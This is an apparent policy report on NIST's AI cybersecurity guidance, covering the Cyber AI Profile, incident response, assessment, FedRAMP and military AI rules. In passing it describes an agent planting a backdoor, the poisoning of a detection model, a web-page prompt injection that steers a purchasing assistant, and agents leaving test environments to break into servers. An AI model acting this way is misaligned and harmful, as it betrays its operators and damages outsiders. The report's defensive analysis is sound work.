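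A reader commenting on NIST's August post raised a more persuasive objection, that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. The backdoor in Priya's branch is an example, because the agent needed only the access that its task required. Human programmers can abuse their access in the same way, and companies rely on code review to catch them. But a stranger commenting on a bug report is unlikely to turn an employee against the company, and a programmer who plants a backdoor risks prosecution. Agents can also produce far more code than the company's reviewers can read.

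Neither position is quite right, because "existing controls" could mean the full SP 800-53 catalogue or just the moderate baseline, and the catalogue covers much more of the problem. IA-9 and AC-3(2) are in no baseline, and AU-10 is only in the high one. A company could therefore apply the whole moderate baseline strictly and still have agents without identities, logs that don't prove who authorized an action, and no second approval for dangerous commands.

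NIST could close most of that gap in IR 8605D by adding these controls and filling in their blanks, so that assessors could enforce them. AC-3(2) has a blank for the actions that need two approvals. AU-3(1) has one for extra details in log entries, where NIST could require entries to identify the agent, its run and the person it acts for. IA-5 has one for how often to replace credentials, and "at the end of each task" would suit many agents.

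Delegation seems to need new control wording. NIST could write an enhancement to AC-6 under which an agent can pass on only permissions it has, and only for as long as it has them. Organizations could meet that requirement now through their authorization servers, without waiting for the IETF to agree on a format for recording the chain of delegation.

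## The Cybersecurity Framework profile for AI

Someone at the booking company has to decide whether narrowing its coding agent's permissions should come before the security team's other work. NIST wrote the CSF to help with such decisions, and its subcategories cover 106 security outcomes. The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) suggests a priority for each outcome and adds advice where AI makes a difference. It is written for organizations that already have a cybersecurity programme, so it concentrates on what AI changes.

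### Secure, Defend and Thwart

The profile has three focus areas:

- *Secure* is about protecting an organization's own AI systems, along with their data and suppliers.
- *Defend* is about using AI for security work, such as picking out the serious threats among thousands of alerts.
- *Thwart* is about withstanding attackers who use AI.

Organizations that use no AI still need Thwart because attackers can use AI against them. Megas and colleagues describe fake voices and videos that make phishing more convincing, AI-generated malware that gets past antivirus software, and agents that carry out several stages of an attack autonomously. Such attacks often exploit familiar weaknesses, but they are faster and take less skill. Much of the advice is therefore to do ordinary security work sooner. For example, maintaining and replacing software is a High priority for Thwart but has the lowest rating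 for Secure and Defend.

The focus areas overlap, because an AI system that defends a network also needs protection. One example in the draft is a detection model that keeps learning from daily network activity. An attacker finds a way to set off its alarm and repeats it without causing any damage. The model learns to treat these alarms as false and stops raising them, so the attacker can later use the same behavior in a real attack without setting off the alarm. Megas and colleagues advise organizations to turn off this kind of continuous learning or to check the data before the model learns from it.

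### What each row contains

The profile has one table for each of the CSF's six functions and one row for each subcategory. Each row starts with the CSF outcome, which NIST has left unchanged. It then gives "general considerations", which apply to more than one focus area, and a list of related SP 800-53 controls.

The rest of the row has a column for each focus area, with a proposed priority, advice and references. The Defend column may also include ways to use AI to achieve the outcome. The references include laws, standards and research, such as MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Many Thwart cells have no AI-specific references yet.

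There are three priority levels:

- *High (1)*: the most critical outcomes, which an organization should usually address first.
- *Moderate (2)*: the outcomes to address next.
- *Foundational (3)*: outcomes that are important but may be less urgent.

Megas and colleagues stress that "Foundational" doesn't mean low priority and that organizations should consider all 106 subcategories.

When AI doesn't change how to achieve an outcome, the cell contains the phrase "Standard cybersecurity practices apply". About 70 of the 106 Thwart cells contain this phrase, sometimes followed by a reason for the priority.

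### An inventory, a supplier and an incident

These three rows come from the Identify, Govern and Respond functions. The numbers are the proposed priorities.

| | ID.AM-02, software inventory | GV.SC-07, supplier risk | RS.AN-03, incident analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSF outcome | The organization maintains inventories of its software, services and systems | The organization understands, records, assesses and monitors the risks from a supplier throughout the relationship | The organization establishes what happened in an incident and its root cause |
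| General considerations | AI features inside existing systems make it harder to keep an inventory current | None | Analysts may need new tools |
| Secure | 2: standard practices, though AI inside purchased products can be hard to identify | 1: largely the same methods as for other software, but extremely important | 1: new expertise and tools for attacks such as adversarial inputs |
| Defend | 2: include models, interfaces, keys, agents and data, with their connections and permissions | 1: continuously monitor suppliers' models, datasets and interfaces for leaks and tampering | 1: analyse model logs and records of where data came from |
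| Thwart | 3: standard practices | 3: standard practices | 1: look for signs that the attacker used AI |

The most useful advice on inventories, a list of things to include, is in the Defend column, although it would suit any AI system. A company that only wants to secure its customer chatbot could easily skip it.

A High priority doesn't always mean new work, since the Secure column of the supplier row mostly calls for existing methods. The row's Foundational rating for Thwart is harder to justify. Megas and colleagues rate Thwart as Moderate in GV.SC-01, which covers the whole supply chain programme, because attackers may use AI against suppliers that have access to an organization's data. That is also a good reason to monitor those suppliers under GV.SC-07.

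For incident analysis, the related controls include SI-2(7), Root Cause Analysis. The Thwart advice will be difficult to follow, because a phishing email written by AI may look just like one written by a person, but the effort can still be worthwhile. According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview*, participants in its 2025 working sessions said that knowing whether an attack uses AI helps an organization decide how to respond. For example, a team might disconnect a system immediately if the attack is automated, instead of watching the intruder for a while first.

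### Where the high priorities are

A count of all 106 rows gives these totals:

| Function and priority | Subcategories | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern, High | 31 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Identify, High | 21 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Protect, High | 22 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Detect, High | 11 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Respond, High | 13 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Recover, High | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **All functions, High** | 106 | 23 | 28 | 24 |
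| **All functions, Moderate** | 106 | 33 | 43 | 44 |
| **All functions, Foundational** | 106 | 50 | 35 | 38 |

Nearly half of the Secure ratings are Foundational, which fits NIST's view that AI systems need mostly the same protection as other software. Defend has the most High ratings, partly because its column covers opportunities as well as risks.

Megas and colleagues suggest that an organization might begin with only the High priorities. Each focus area has between 23 and 28 High-priority subcategories, but all three together have 48, almost half of those in the CSF and too many for a small team to treat as urgent.

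Only six subcategories are High in every focus area, and they are a more manageable place to start. Three are about risk assessment: identifying vulnerabilities (ID.RA-01), identifying threats (ID.RA-03), and estimating their likelihood and impact (ID.RA-04). The others are general staff training (PR.AT-01), logging (PR.PS-04) and incident analysis (RS.AN-03).

The ratings for Recover look too low. The only High rating is under Defend, for choosing and ordering recovery actions (RC.RP-02), where AI can help calculate which systems to restore first. Secure has no High ratings, although Megas and colleagues warn that an organization may have to retrain a model completely after a serious incident. An organization that hasn't planned for this could be without the model for weeks.

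Megas and colleagues call setting the priorities a "subjective exercise", based on observations in the field and expert judgment. They also drew on published research and public working sessions. They give reasons for many of the priorities but no scoring method, so other experts could reasonably set different ones. The priorities don't reflect how difficult an outcome is to achieve, and organizations can change them to suit their own risks.

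### A hospital that buys its AI

Suppose a hospital has a security team of four and uses three AI products. One writes up consultations, another moves scans with signs of a stroke to the front of the radiologists' queue, and the third sorts security alerts. Some staff also use public chatbots. Secure applies to the hospital even though it builds no AI, because the profile covers AI that organizations buy.

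In the CSF, a *current profile* describes the outcomes an organization achieves now, and a *target profile* describes the ones it wants to achieve. The organization compares the two to find its gaps, then writes a plan to close them. For six subcategories, the hospital's work might look like this:

| Subcategory | Current profile | Target profile | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID.AM-02, software inventory | Lists products, but not which ones contain AI | Lists every AI feature and the patient data it can reach | Ask all suppliers by the end of March |
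| GV.SC-07, supplier risk | Reviews suppliers before signing a contract | Also reviews them when they change a model | Add notice of model changes to contracts at renewal |
| GV.OC-05, services the hospital depends on | Assumes that the stroke tool is always available | Radiology can work safely without it | Write a manual procedure and practise it twice a year |
| DE.CM-03, staff activity | Doesn't know who uses public chatbots | Notices when staff share patient data with them | Approve one assistant and monitor the use of others |
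| PR.AT-01, staff training | Teaches staff to spot badly written phishing emails | Staff also expect fake voices | Have the help desk call back on a known number before resetting a password |
| RS.AN-03, incident analysis | Can examine only its own servers | Can trace a wrong note to the recording and model version behind it | Require access to suppliers' logs |

The hospital should inventory its software and services (ID.AM-02) before it addresses supplier risk (GV.SC-07), even though the proposed priority is Moderate for the inventory and High for supplier risk under Secure and Defend. It can't monitor a supplier's AI if it doesn't know the AI is there. The hospital might find, for example, that an update to its appointment system now sends patients' messages to another company's model for summarizing, which nobody at the hospital approved.

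An organization that only buys software needs to approach some subcategories differently. PR.PS-06, on secure software development, has Moderate priority in all three focus areas. The hospital develops no software, so it could ask its suppliers for evidence that they follow SP 800-218A.

The plan also depends on what suppliers will accept. A large company may refuse to notify one hospital of every model change. If so, the hospital could run the same 50 old scans through the stroke tool each month and compare the results with the radiologists' diagnoses. This wouldn't catch every change, but a sudden increase in missed strokes would show that something was wrong.

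The hospital can also use the comparison when it asks its board for money. "We can't investigate an error in a patient's notes" is easier for a board to understand than a request for better logs. After six months, the security team updates the current profile and checks which gaps remain.

### From the concept paper to 1,400 comments

NIST published a concept paper for the profile in February 2025. Respondents confirmed that organizations needed guidance and agreed that the CSF was the right starting point. At a workshop that April, participants supported the profile's direction and proposed priorities and resources. NIST held three working sessions in August and September, one for each focus area. When it released the preliminary draft on 16 December, NIST said that more than 6,500 people had joined the project's community of interest.

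The comment period ran until 30 January 2026 and included a second workshop on 14 January. Megas and colleagues' report on that workshop, IR 8607, lists governance and the ways attackers can reach AI systems among the main themes. Participants also wanted guidance for specific risks, and resources such as use cases to make the profile easier to apply. NIST published the report in August 2026, together with IR 8578, *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026), which covers the 2025 workshop.

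NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft in 144 submissions. Over half of the comments were technical points about the advice on individual subcategories. Commenters also asked NIST to explain its priorities, clarify how the focus areas relate to one another, and say more about AI agents and supply chains. NIST discussed the feedback in three online sessions in 2026, which covered the profile's elements and contents (28 April), extending its technical material (5 May), and usability (12 May).

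NIST had planned to release an initial public draft in 2026, but it was still reviewing comments in mid-November, and no newer draft appears to have come out by early December. The project's roadmap also includes a third workshop and possibly a second public draft, so the final version probably won't come out soon.

### Seventy-two pages of tables

The tables take up 72 pages, and many cells repeat one another. Six rows contain almost the same sentence about AI spotting unusual patterns faster than other tools. Some advice is too vague to act on. Under GV.PO-02, the profile advises organizations to update their AI policies more often but doesn't specify how often or what should prompt an update.

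The profile's length is partly a problem of format. A security manager who could filter the tables for High priorities under Secure would have 23 rows to read. Commenters asked for sortable tables, and NIST had already asked reviewers whether a spreadsheet or its online reference tool would be more useful. NIST could offer either without rewriting any of the advice.

Vagueness is harder to fix, because NIST wants the profile to suit a restaurant as well as a power company. A fixed schedule for policy updates would be wrong for many readers, but advice can be specific without one. Under ID.AM-03, Megas and colleagues recommend separating network traffic into four groups by source: staff, conventional automated processes, internal AI tools, and anything outside the organization. Almost any organization can understand that and judge whether it is worth doing. For GV.PO-02, NIST could similarly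 recommend a policy review whenever an AI product gains access to new data.

NIST also needs to explain the phrase "Standard cybersecurity practices apply" more clearly. Commenters asked what it meant, even though the draft defines it. An organization with a strong security programme can reasonably move on when it reads the phrase, but one with a weak programme may wrongly conclude that it has nothing to do.

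### Will the advice last?

Participants in the January workshop worried, with good reason, about how quickly the profile would age. The draft describes defence by groups of AI agents as an experiment by some teams, but organizations have since begun using agents much more widely. Unless NIST revises the priorities, a final version in 2027 would contain ones that experts first proposed in 2025.

The CSF outcomes should last much longer. PR.AA-01, which covers managing identities and credentials, will apply to whatever agents companies use in five years. The advice to give each AI system a traceable identity doesn't depend on a particular model or product either. The priorities and references are more likely to go out of date, so NIST could date them and update them separately from the rest of the profile.

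Megas and colleagues deliberately don't define AI, so that the profile will stay useful as the technology changes. Their examples of AI include language models, but also search engines, scheduling software and rules written by people. If the hospital counted all of these, its AI inventory would include much of its ordinary software. The glossary is still empty, and the draft uses both "AI SBOM" and "AIBOM" for a list of an AI system's components.

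A broad scope prevents a supplier from avoiding questions by calling its product "analytics" or "automation", but people working on the same inventory need to agree on what to count. Until NIST adds a glossary, the hospital could write its own rule, such as listing any product that learned from data and can either affect patient care or read patient records. That rule would include the stroke tool and exclude a fixed formula for scheduling nurses.

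### Two frameworks for one AI system

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) covers the responsible use of AI more broadly. It refers readers to the CSF for cybersecurity risks, and the profile covers only cybersecurity. In theory, an organization can use the AI RMF and the profile together without duplicating work.

The boundary is less clear in practice, because the profile includes advice on bias in the data used to evaluate models, on telling users about a model's limitations, and on deciding who is accountable for an autonomous system's actions. In a hospital that follows both frameworks, the security and clinical safety teams might send the same questionnaire to the same supplier.

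Some of this overlap is useful. If the note-taking product starts leaving out patients' allergies, the hospital won't know at first whether the cause is an attack, a faulty update or a weakness the product always had, so security staff and doctors need to investigate together. But if the product has always worked badly for patients with strong accents, the hospital should deal with that mainly under the AI RMF.

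NIST plans to map the final profile to the AI RMF, which would show organizations where the same work can serve both. It is also revising the AI RMF, so the mapping will have to wait for a later version of the profile. Until then, the hospital can avoid much of the duplicate work by having both teams share one inventory and one supplier review.

### Why the details are in the overlays

NIST limits the profile to outcomes and is putting more of the implementation detail in the SP 800-53 overlays, partly because organizations can achieve the same outcome in very different ways. For example, under PR.AA-05, access permissions should follow the principle of least privilege. A hospital might ask a supplier to limit which patient records its product can open. A company that trains its own model needs separate accounts for its training pipeline and its live service, as NIST suggests in its draft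 overlay for predictive AI.

Putting both kinds of advice in the profile would make it even longer. NIST plans four overlays, and writing detailed instructions for all 106 subcategories for each overlay would produce 424 sets. Many organizations use the CSF without SP 800-53, so a profile full of control numbers would be less useful to them.

The list of SP 800-53 controls in each row connects the two documents only weakly. Megas and colleagues copied the lists from NIST's existing mapping between the CSF and SP 800-53, so they don't show which controls matter most for AI. For example, the row on protecting data in use (PR.DS-10) lists SC-7 (Boundary Protection) but not its enhancement SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration, for which NIST has drafted AI advice. NIST could add the overlays' entries to these rows as it publishes them.

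Until then, organizations have to work out the details from the general catalogue. For GV.SC-07, the profile lists SA-9, External System Services, which has a blank for how an organization monitors its suppliers' compliance. The hospital could fill in the blank with access to the logs it needs for investigations and an annual review of each supplier's security.

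## Vulnerability reports and incident response

Access to a supplier's logs helps the hospital only if someone knows how to investigate a fault and get it fixed. With ordinary software, a developer reproduces the problem, finds the faulty code, changes it and releases a patch. Each step is harder when the flaw is in a model.

### A flaw with no line number

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a leak on one try and a harmless answer on the next. If a model leaks a secret in a fraction *p* of its replies to a prompt, the chance of seeing no leak in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If one reply in 200 contains the leak, a developer who tries the prompt 20 times has a 90% chance of missing it and may close the report as a false alarm. After a fix, the developer needs about 600 consecutive replies without a leak to be 95% confident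 that the rate is below one in 200.

Developers can respond to a flaw within hours by adding a filter or a new instruction to the model, but the flaw stays in the weights. More training changes the weights but can affect other behaviour, so a model trained to stop revealing addresses might refuse to confirm a customer's own address. Retraining a large model from scratch can take months and cost tens of millions of dollars.

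### Nine tasks for finding and fixing flaws

The last group of tasks in SP 800-218A, Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV), covers this work. RV.1.1 and RV.2.2 have high priority, and the others have medium priority.

| Task | For any software | What the profile adds for models |
|---|---|---|
| RV.1.1 | Collect reports of possible flaws and investigate the credible ones | Log and analyse all inputs and outputs, tell users how to report problems, and follow vulnerability and incident databases |
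| RV.1.2 | Look for flaws nobody has reported | Scan and test models often, mainly with automated tools, and audit them periodically |
| RV.1.3 | Have a policy for disclosing and fixing flaws | Include model flaws in it, and tell users about models' limitations |
| RV.2.1 | Learn enough about each flaw to plan a response | Possibly analyse inputs and outputs in depth for abnormal behaviour |
| RV.2.2 | Plan and carry out the response | Consider the cost of rebuilding, and decide when to withdraw a model or return to an earlier version |
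| RV.3.1 | Find the root cause | Review stored training data, which can reveal some causes |
| RV.3.2 | Look for patterns in the causes | Nothing |
| RV.3.3 | Find and fix similar flaws before anyone reports them | Nothing |
| RV.3.4 | Change the development process so that the cause doesn't recur | Nothing |

In RV.1.1, Booth and colleagues define "users" as the organizations that build on a model or buy products containing it. Someone who finds their own phone number in a chatbot's answer isn't a user in this sense, even though they may be the first to notice the leak. Developers should also give the public a way to report problems.

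RV.2.2 also suggests being ready to stop using a model at any time and to carry on by other means. This is much easier for a company whose staff still answer some customers than for one that has let those staff go.

RV.3.3 needs advice specific to AI. Programmers can search their code for other copies of a mistake, but they can't search a model's weights in the same way. Developers can instead check other models trained on the same data. PS.3.2 already recommends keeping track of models trained on sensitive data, so NIST could refer to it in RV.3.3.

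### Incident response under SP 800-61

When a flaw has harmed someone, an organization has to do more than fix it. NIST's general guidance on incident response is SP 800-61 Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It defines an incident as an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system. Violations of law or security policy, and imminent threats of them, also count.

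The previous edition, from 2012, described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. That suited a time when incidents were relatively rare and teams usually dealt with them in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues replaced the cycle with a model based on the six CSF functions:

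- Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which is part of everyday risk management.
- Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself.
- Improvement, a category within Identify, connects the two. Staff pass on lessons as they learn them instead of waiting for a final meeting.

The new edition is a CSF community profile that gives each outcome a priority. It leaves out most technical instructions because they change too often and differ too much between organizations.

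### A stranger's address

The furniture retailer from the earlier example has fine-tuned an open-weight model on old support chats. Suppose it first removed names, emails and phone numbers, but missed the delivery notes customers typed in their own words. In June, a customer asks the assistant about a late sofa, and the reply includes another household's address and front-door code. She sends the retailer a screenshot.

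Outcome RS.MA-02 is to triage and validate reports, including those from outsiders. An employee enters the customer's question ten times and gets a normal answer each time, but the security team finds the original reply in the logs. The leak is an incident under NIST's definition because it exposed confidential information, even though nobody attacked the assistant. The team declares an incident (DE.AE-08) and classifies it as a data breach (RS.MA-03).

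To stop the leak, the retailer switches the assistant off and has staff answer the chats. Nelson and colleagues note that teams sometimes delay containment to observe an attacker, but this incident has no attacker. The team saves a copy of the model as evidence before anyone replaces it.

*Finding the cause.* The address could have come from several places. If it was in a document that the assistant retrieved, ordinary code probably fetched the wrong customer's order, and a programmer can patch it. If it was only in the old chats, the model memorized it during fine-tuning. If it was in neither, the model may have invented it or learned it before the retailer downloaded it. To tell these apart, the retailer must have kept the right records before the leak:

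| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether the leaks began with a particular update |
| Full prompt, with the developer's instructions and earlier messages | Whether the customer typed the address herself or tried to extract it |
| Output | What the assistant revealed, and to whom |
| Retrieved documents, as they were at the time | Whether the assistant fetched someone else's order |
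| Fine-tuning data | Whether the model could have memorized the address |

The team finds the address in the fine-tuning data and nowhere in the prompt or the retrieved documents, so the model memorized it. Without a copy of the retrieved documents, the team couldn't have ruled out a fault in the order system, because orders change after delivery. In PW.5.1, Booth and colleagues give prompts and user data as examples of inputs to log, and they should add retrieved documents. But keeping all this creates another store of customers' personal details that the retailer has to protect and eventually delete.

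Nelson and colleagues call estimating an incident's magnitude (RS.AN-08) one of the hardest parts of the response. The team searches 600,000 logged replies for text from the old chats and finds 31 that reveal details of 19 households. The search misses anything the model reworded. The team also prompts the model with the openings of old chats, and about once in 200 tries it completes them with private details. A second model, which drafts emails, was trained on the same chats, so the team tests it too.

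Under RS.CO-02, the retailer notifies affected people as laws and contracts require. The 19 households are clearly affected. The retailer's lawyers have to decide whether it must also notify customers whose details the model may have memorized but isn't known to have revealed.

In most incidents, eradication (RS.MI-02) means deleting malware, disabling stolen accounts and fixing the flaws an attacker used. Deleting the addresses from the old chats does not change the model's weights, so the retailer has to return to the model it originally downloaded and fine-tune it again on properly cleaned chats, which might take a day.

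*Going back into service.* The retailer can't recover by restoring a clean backup, as teams often do, because every backup of the fine-tuned model contains the same addresses. It therefore tests the new model before releasing it. The old model leaked about once in 19,000 replies in ordinary use, so showing an improvement with ordinary questions would take about 58,000 replies without a leak. The chat openings caused leaks far more often, so about 600 clean replies to them are enough. That result applies only to the kind of prompt tested, so the team should also try other ways of extracting addresses. It also checks that the assistant can still handle returns and late deliveries.

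The retailer then updates its data checks under PW.3.1 to search free text for addresses. It keeps the leaking model under restricted access while it may need the model as evidence, and sets a date for deleting it.

### What the May workshop found missing

NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, after the White House's AI Action Plan directed it to help bring AI into incident response standards. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the workshop report (IR 8621) in November, more than 400 people took part. They discussed current practice, gaps in preparedness and response, and the duties of the organizations involved.

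NIST plans to update its incident response guidelines, including SP 800-61, and to explore new resources to help model developers prepare. Its other areas for future work are monitoring, collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Earlier, in a March report on AI systems already in use, NIST (2026) recorded repeated calls for guidance on methods such as incident monitoring.

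If the retailer had fine-tuned its model through an AI lab's online service, no one could have investigated the leak alone. The lab would have held the weights and perhaps the logs, the retailer the old chats, and the customer the screenshot. Nelson and colleagues recommend that contracts define each party's responsibilities, how information flows between them, and who may act on the other's behalf, for example by shutting down a service. They also point out that a provider may notice an attack sooner because it can compare events across its customers.

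This is good advice, but a small retailer may not know which AI-specific duties to put in the contract. NIST could list the main ones in its update, such as who stores prompts and retrieved documents, for how long, and whether the lab must keep old model versions for investigations. SP 800-61 no longer contains detailed instructions, so NIST could put the technical advice on its incident response web page, which is easier to revise.

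NIST also has to decide which incidents the guidance is for. At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed two categories:

- *AI cybersecurity incidents*, in which an adversary compromises the security of an AI system, for example by poisoning its data or stealing the model.
- *AI-induced incidents*, in which the use or failure of AI causes harm in some other way, for example through false answers or help with a crime.

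The retailer's leak doesn't fit neatly into either category. There was no adversary, but the harm came from a loss of confidentiality, which the second category excludes. The first category's more detailed working definition doesn't require an adversary, so it would cover the leak.

Raunak and Cihon planned a first workstream for attacks on AI and a second for misuse and malfunction, particularly where these threaten national security or public safety. A model that accidentally reveals customers' addresses could end up a low priority in both. NIST could avoid this by stating that accidental leaks belong in the update to SP 800-61.

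### When an agent harms an outsider

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions during training and evaluation. The practices cover five stages, from preparation to reporting, and refer to CSF outcomes. They are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although NSA (2026) encourages every organization that uses AI to adopt them.

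The agencies distinguish these control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both. If an agent leaves its test environment and breaks into someone else's server, the developer has a control incident and the server's owner has a cybersecurity incident. The owner may not know that an AI agent was responsible.

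The agencies' guidance does include victims, although Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticizes it for leaving them "dangerously exposed". Practice 8 is to coordinate with affected parties, and practice 2 includes setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents and provide information. Two other practices cover notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

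The criticism still has merit, because the practices are voluntary and a reporting channel helps only victims who already suspect an agent and know whose it is. The server's owner probably has no contract requiring the developer to warn it. The developer holds most of the evidence, so it should contact the owner as soon as it finds the break-in. A useful warning would include the times of the agent's actions, the accounts and addresses it used, and any data it copied or changed. With those details, the owner could search its logs, replace stolen passwords and begin its own response under SP 800-61.

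## Who must follow the guidance and how compliance is checked

Nearly everything NIST has written specifically for AI is voluntary, including the practices for agent incidents. But federal agencies have to use the SP 800-53 baselines for their AI systems, just as they do for their other systems.

### What binds a federal agency

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its information and systems, including systems that contractors run for it. The act makes FIPS 199 and FIPS 200 mandatory, and FIPS 200 requires agencies to start from the SP 800-53 baselines. In Circular A-130, its policy on managing federal information, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also tells agencies to apply NIST's guidelines. National security systems, such as those for intelligence and military command, have separate rules.

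Agencies can still tailor their baselines. For example, an agency that runs the résumé-scoring model as a moderate-impact system could replace a baseline control with another safeguard if it records the reason and the official who authorizes the system accepts it.

The AI overlays are not binding on their own, and NIST describes them as an optional starting point. An overlay would become binding if an agency adopted it as policy or the authorizing official approved a security plan that included it. An assessor could then hold the system to the overlay's controls and parameters, but not to its discussion text. Because adoption is optional, two agencies could run the same AI product with different AI safeguards and both comply with FISMA.

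| Document | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|
| SP 800-53 baselines | Federal agencies, after tailoring, and contractors that run systems for them |
| AI overlays (IR 8605 series) | Nobody, unless an agency or authorizing official adopts one |
| SP 800-218A | Nobody, unless a contract includes it |
| CSF 2.0 | Federal agencies, under a 2017 executive order |
| CSF profile for AI (IR 8596) | Nobody |

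Each agency's inspector general or an outside auditor evaluates the agency's security programme every year. An agency that does badly can expect a critical report and questions from Congress, but not a fine.

### Assessing one control

SP 800-53A divides each control into statements that an assessor can find "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". The assessor has three methods:

- *Examine*: read documents, inspect settings and records, or watch an activity.
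- *Interview*: ask the people responsible what they do.
- *Test*: operate a safeguard under set conditions and compare the result with what should happen.

The organization decides how thorough the assessment should be. For moderate-impact and high-impact systems, the assessor has to be independent of the people who run the system but can work for the same organization. A failed control doesn't necessarily keep a system out of service, because the authorizing official can accept the risk while staff follow a plan to fix the control.

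Under SI-10, Information Input Validation, for example, an organization checks the validity of the inputs it has listed. For the water company's purchasing assistant, the assessor must therefore establish that the company has a list and checks the inputs on it. The list might contain uploaded files and retrieved web pages, and the company might have rules about file type, length and invisible text.

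| Method | What the assessor does | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Examine | Reads the list, the rules and a sample of logs | The rules exist, and the logs contain rejected files |
| Interview | Asks developers how the checks work and who maintains them | The answers match the documents |
| Test | Submits an oversized file, a program disguised as a PDF and a page with invisible text | The software rejects the first two and removes the text from the third |

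The company passes the assessment. The next day, the model reads a supplier's web page that contains, in an ordinary, visible paragraph, an instruction to rank that supplier first, and the model follows it. The assessor made no mistake, because the page met every rule the company had set.

The assessor could add some prompt injections to the test, but a handful would reveal little. If one malicious page in 20 works, there is a 60% chance that ten such pages will all fail. CA-8, Penetration Testing, comes closer to what the company needs to know, but only the high baseline includes it. Even then, the assessor checks whether the organization ran its tests as often as planned, so a report showing that the testers broke in every time could still satisfy CA-8.

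A pass is more informative for some other controls, such as access rules, because these have a definite right answer, unlike free text. If the assessor tries to replace the model file from an ordinary staff account and can't, that is direct evidence that AC-6 protects the file from that account.

### Cloud services and FedRAMP

Federal agencies use much of their AI through cloud services, so SP 800-53 applies to AI companies mainly through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). A cloud provider goes through one security review, and agencies can reuse the results when they authorize the service. In the traditional process, an independent assessor tests the service against a baseline of controls from SP 800-53.

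That process was slow. By mid-2024, FedRAMP had authorized fewer than 350 services in ten years and had more than 75 waiting for review (FedRAMP, 2025). OMB ordered an overhaul, and the programme is now moving to FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the written description of each control with measurable security outcomes and automated evidence.

In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA) announced that FedRAMP, which it runs, would prioritize conversational AI products for everyday use by federal workers. GSA (2025) wanted products that agencies were asking for, that were already in its purchasing programme, and that could meet the pilot requirements within two months. It also planned to drop the rule that an agency must sponsor a provider's application.

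The first authorizations took longer than planned. FedRAMP listed ChatGPT Enterprise as a priority service due to complete a Low authorization by early November 2025. At the end of December, the first three AI services were on track to finish in January, according to GSA's *AI in action* (2025). On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a 20x Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and the OpenAI API Platform, which lets other companies' software use its models.

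FedRAMP authorization is good evidence of how the service around a model handles things such as accounts, encryption and updates. It doesn't measure how often a prompt injection will succeed against an assistant that an agency's own staff build on the service. The agency still has to decide which files that assistant can search and test it with those files connected.

### Suppliers no longer have to sign

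For some other software, a 2022 OMB policy used to require agencies to obtain a signed self-attestation from the producer before using it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote a standard form for this, with practices taken from the SSDF.

OMB ended the requirement on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security, neglected insecure hardware and diverted agencies from writing their own requirements. Each agency can now develop requirements to suit its needs (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026).

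Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and have policies for checking both. They may continue using the form and may require suppliers to provide a list of software components on request. SP 800-218 is now one of several optional references. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) also describes the earlier resources as still available but discretionary.

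CISA released the attestation form in March 2024, four months before NIST finished SP 800-218A, so a supplier could sign it truthfully without having checked its training data. The loss to AI buyers is therefore smaller than it might seem, though they no longer have an obvious place to add such checks later. An agency that wants a supplier to follow SP 800-218A now has to put that requirement in the contract.

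### Section 1513 and a paused certification scheme

Congress took a firmer approach to military AI in section 1513 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025. The section requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI that the department buys. The department must then make contractors follow the framework by amending its purchasing rules or taking similar action.

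AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces the text, which covers many of the same topics as NIST's AI guidance. The framework must address data poisoning, tampering, theft, insider threats, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. It applies to model weights, training data, source code, algorithms and the software used to evaluate a model. It also covers companies that only store or host a model for the department.

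Congress also set a standard for highly capable AI systems that skilled attackers are likely to want. The strictest requirements must give these systems protection similar to that of national security systems. This is much more definite than the "risk-proportionate" measures in SP 800-218A. But the department must weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, so the final rules could be milder than the standard suggests.

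Where feasible, the department must draw on NIST's SP 800 series and build on its own Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC checks whether contractors protect sensitive government information, mostly against SP 800-171, which NIST derived from the moderate baseline. The overlays belong to the IR series, so Congress's reference to the SP 800 series does not cover them, but the department can still use them.

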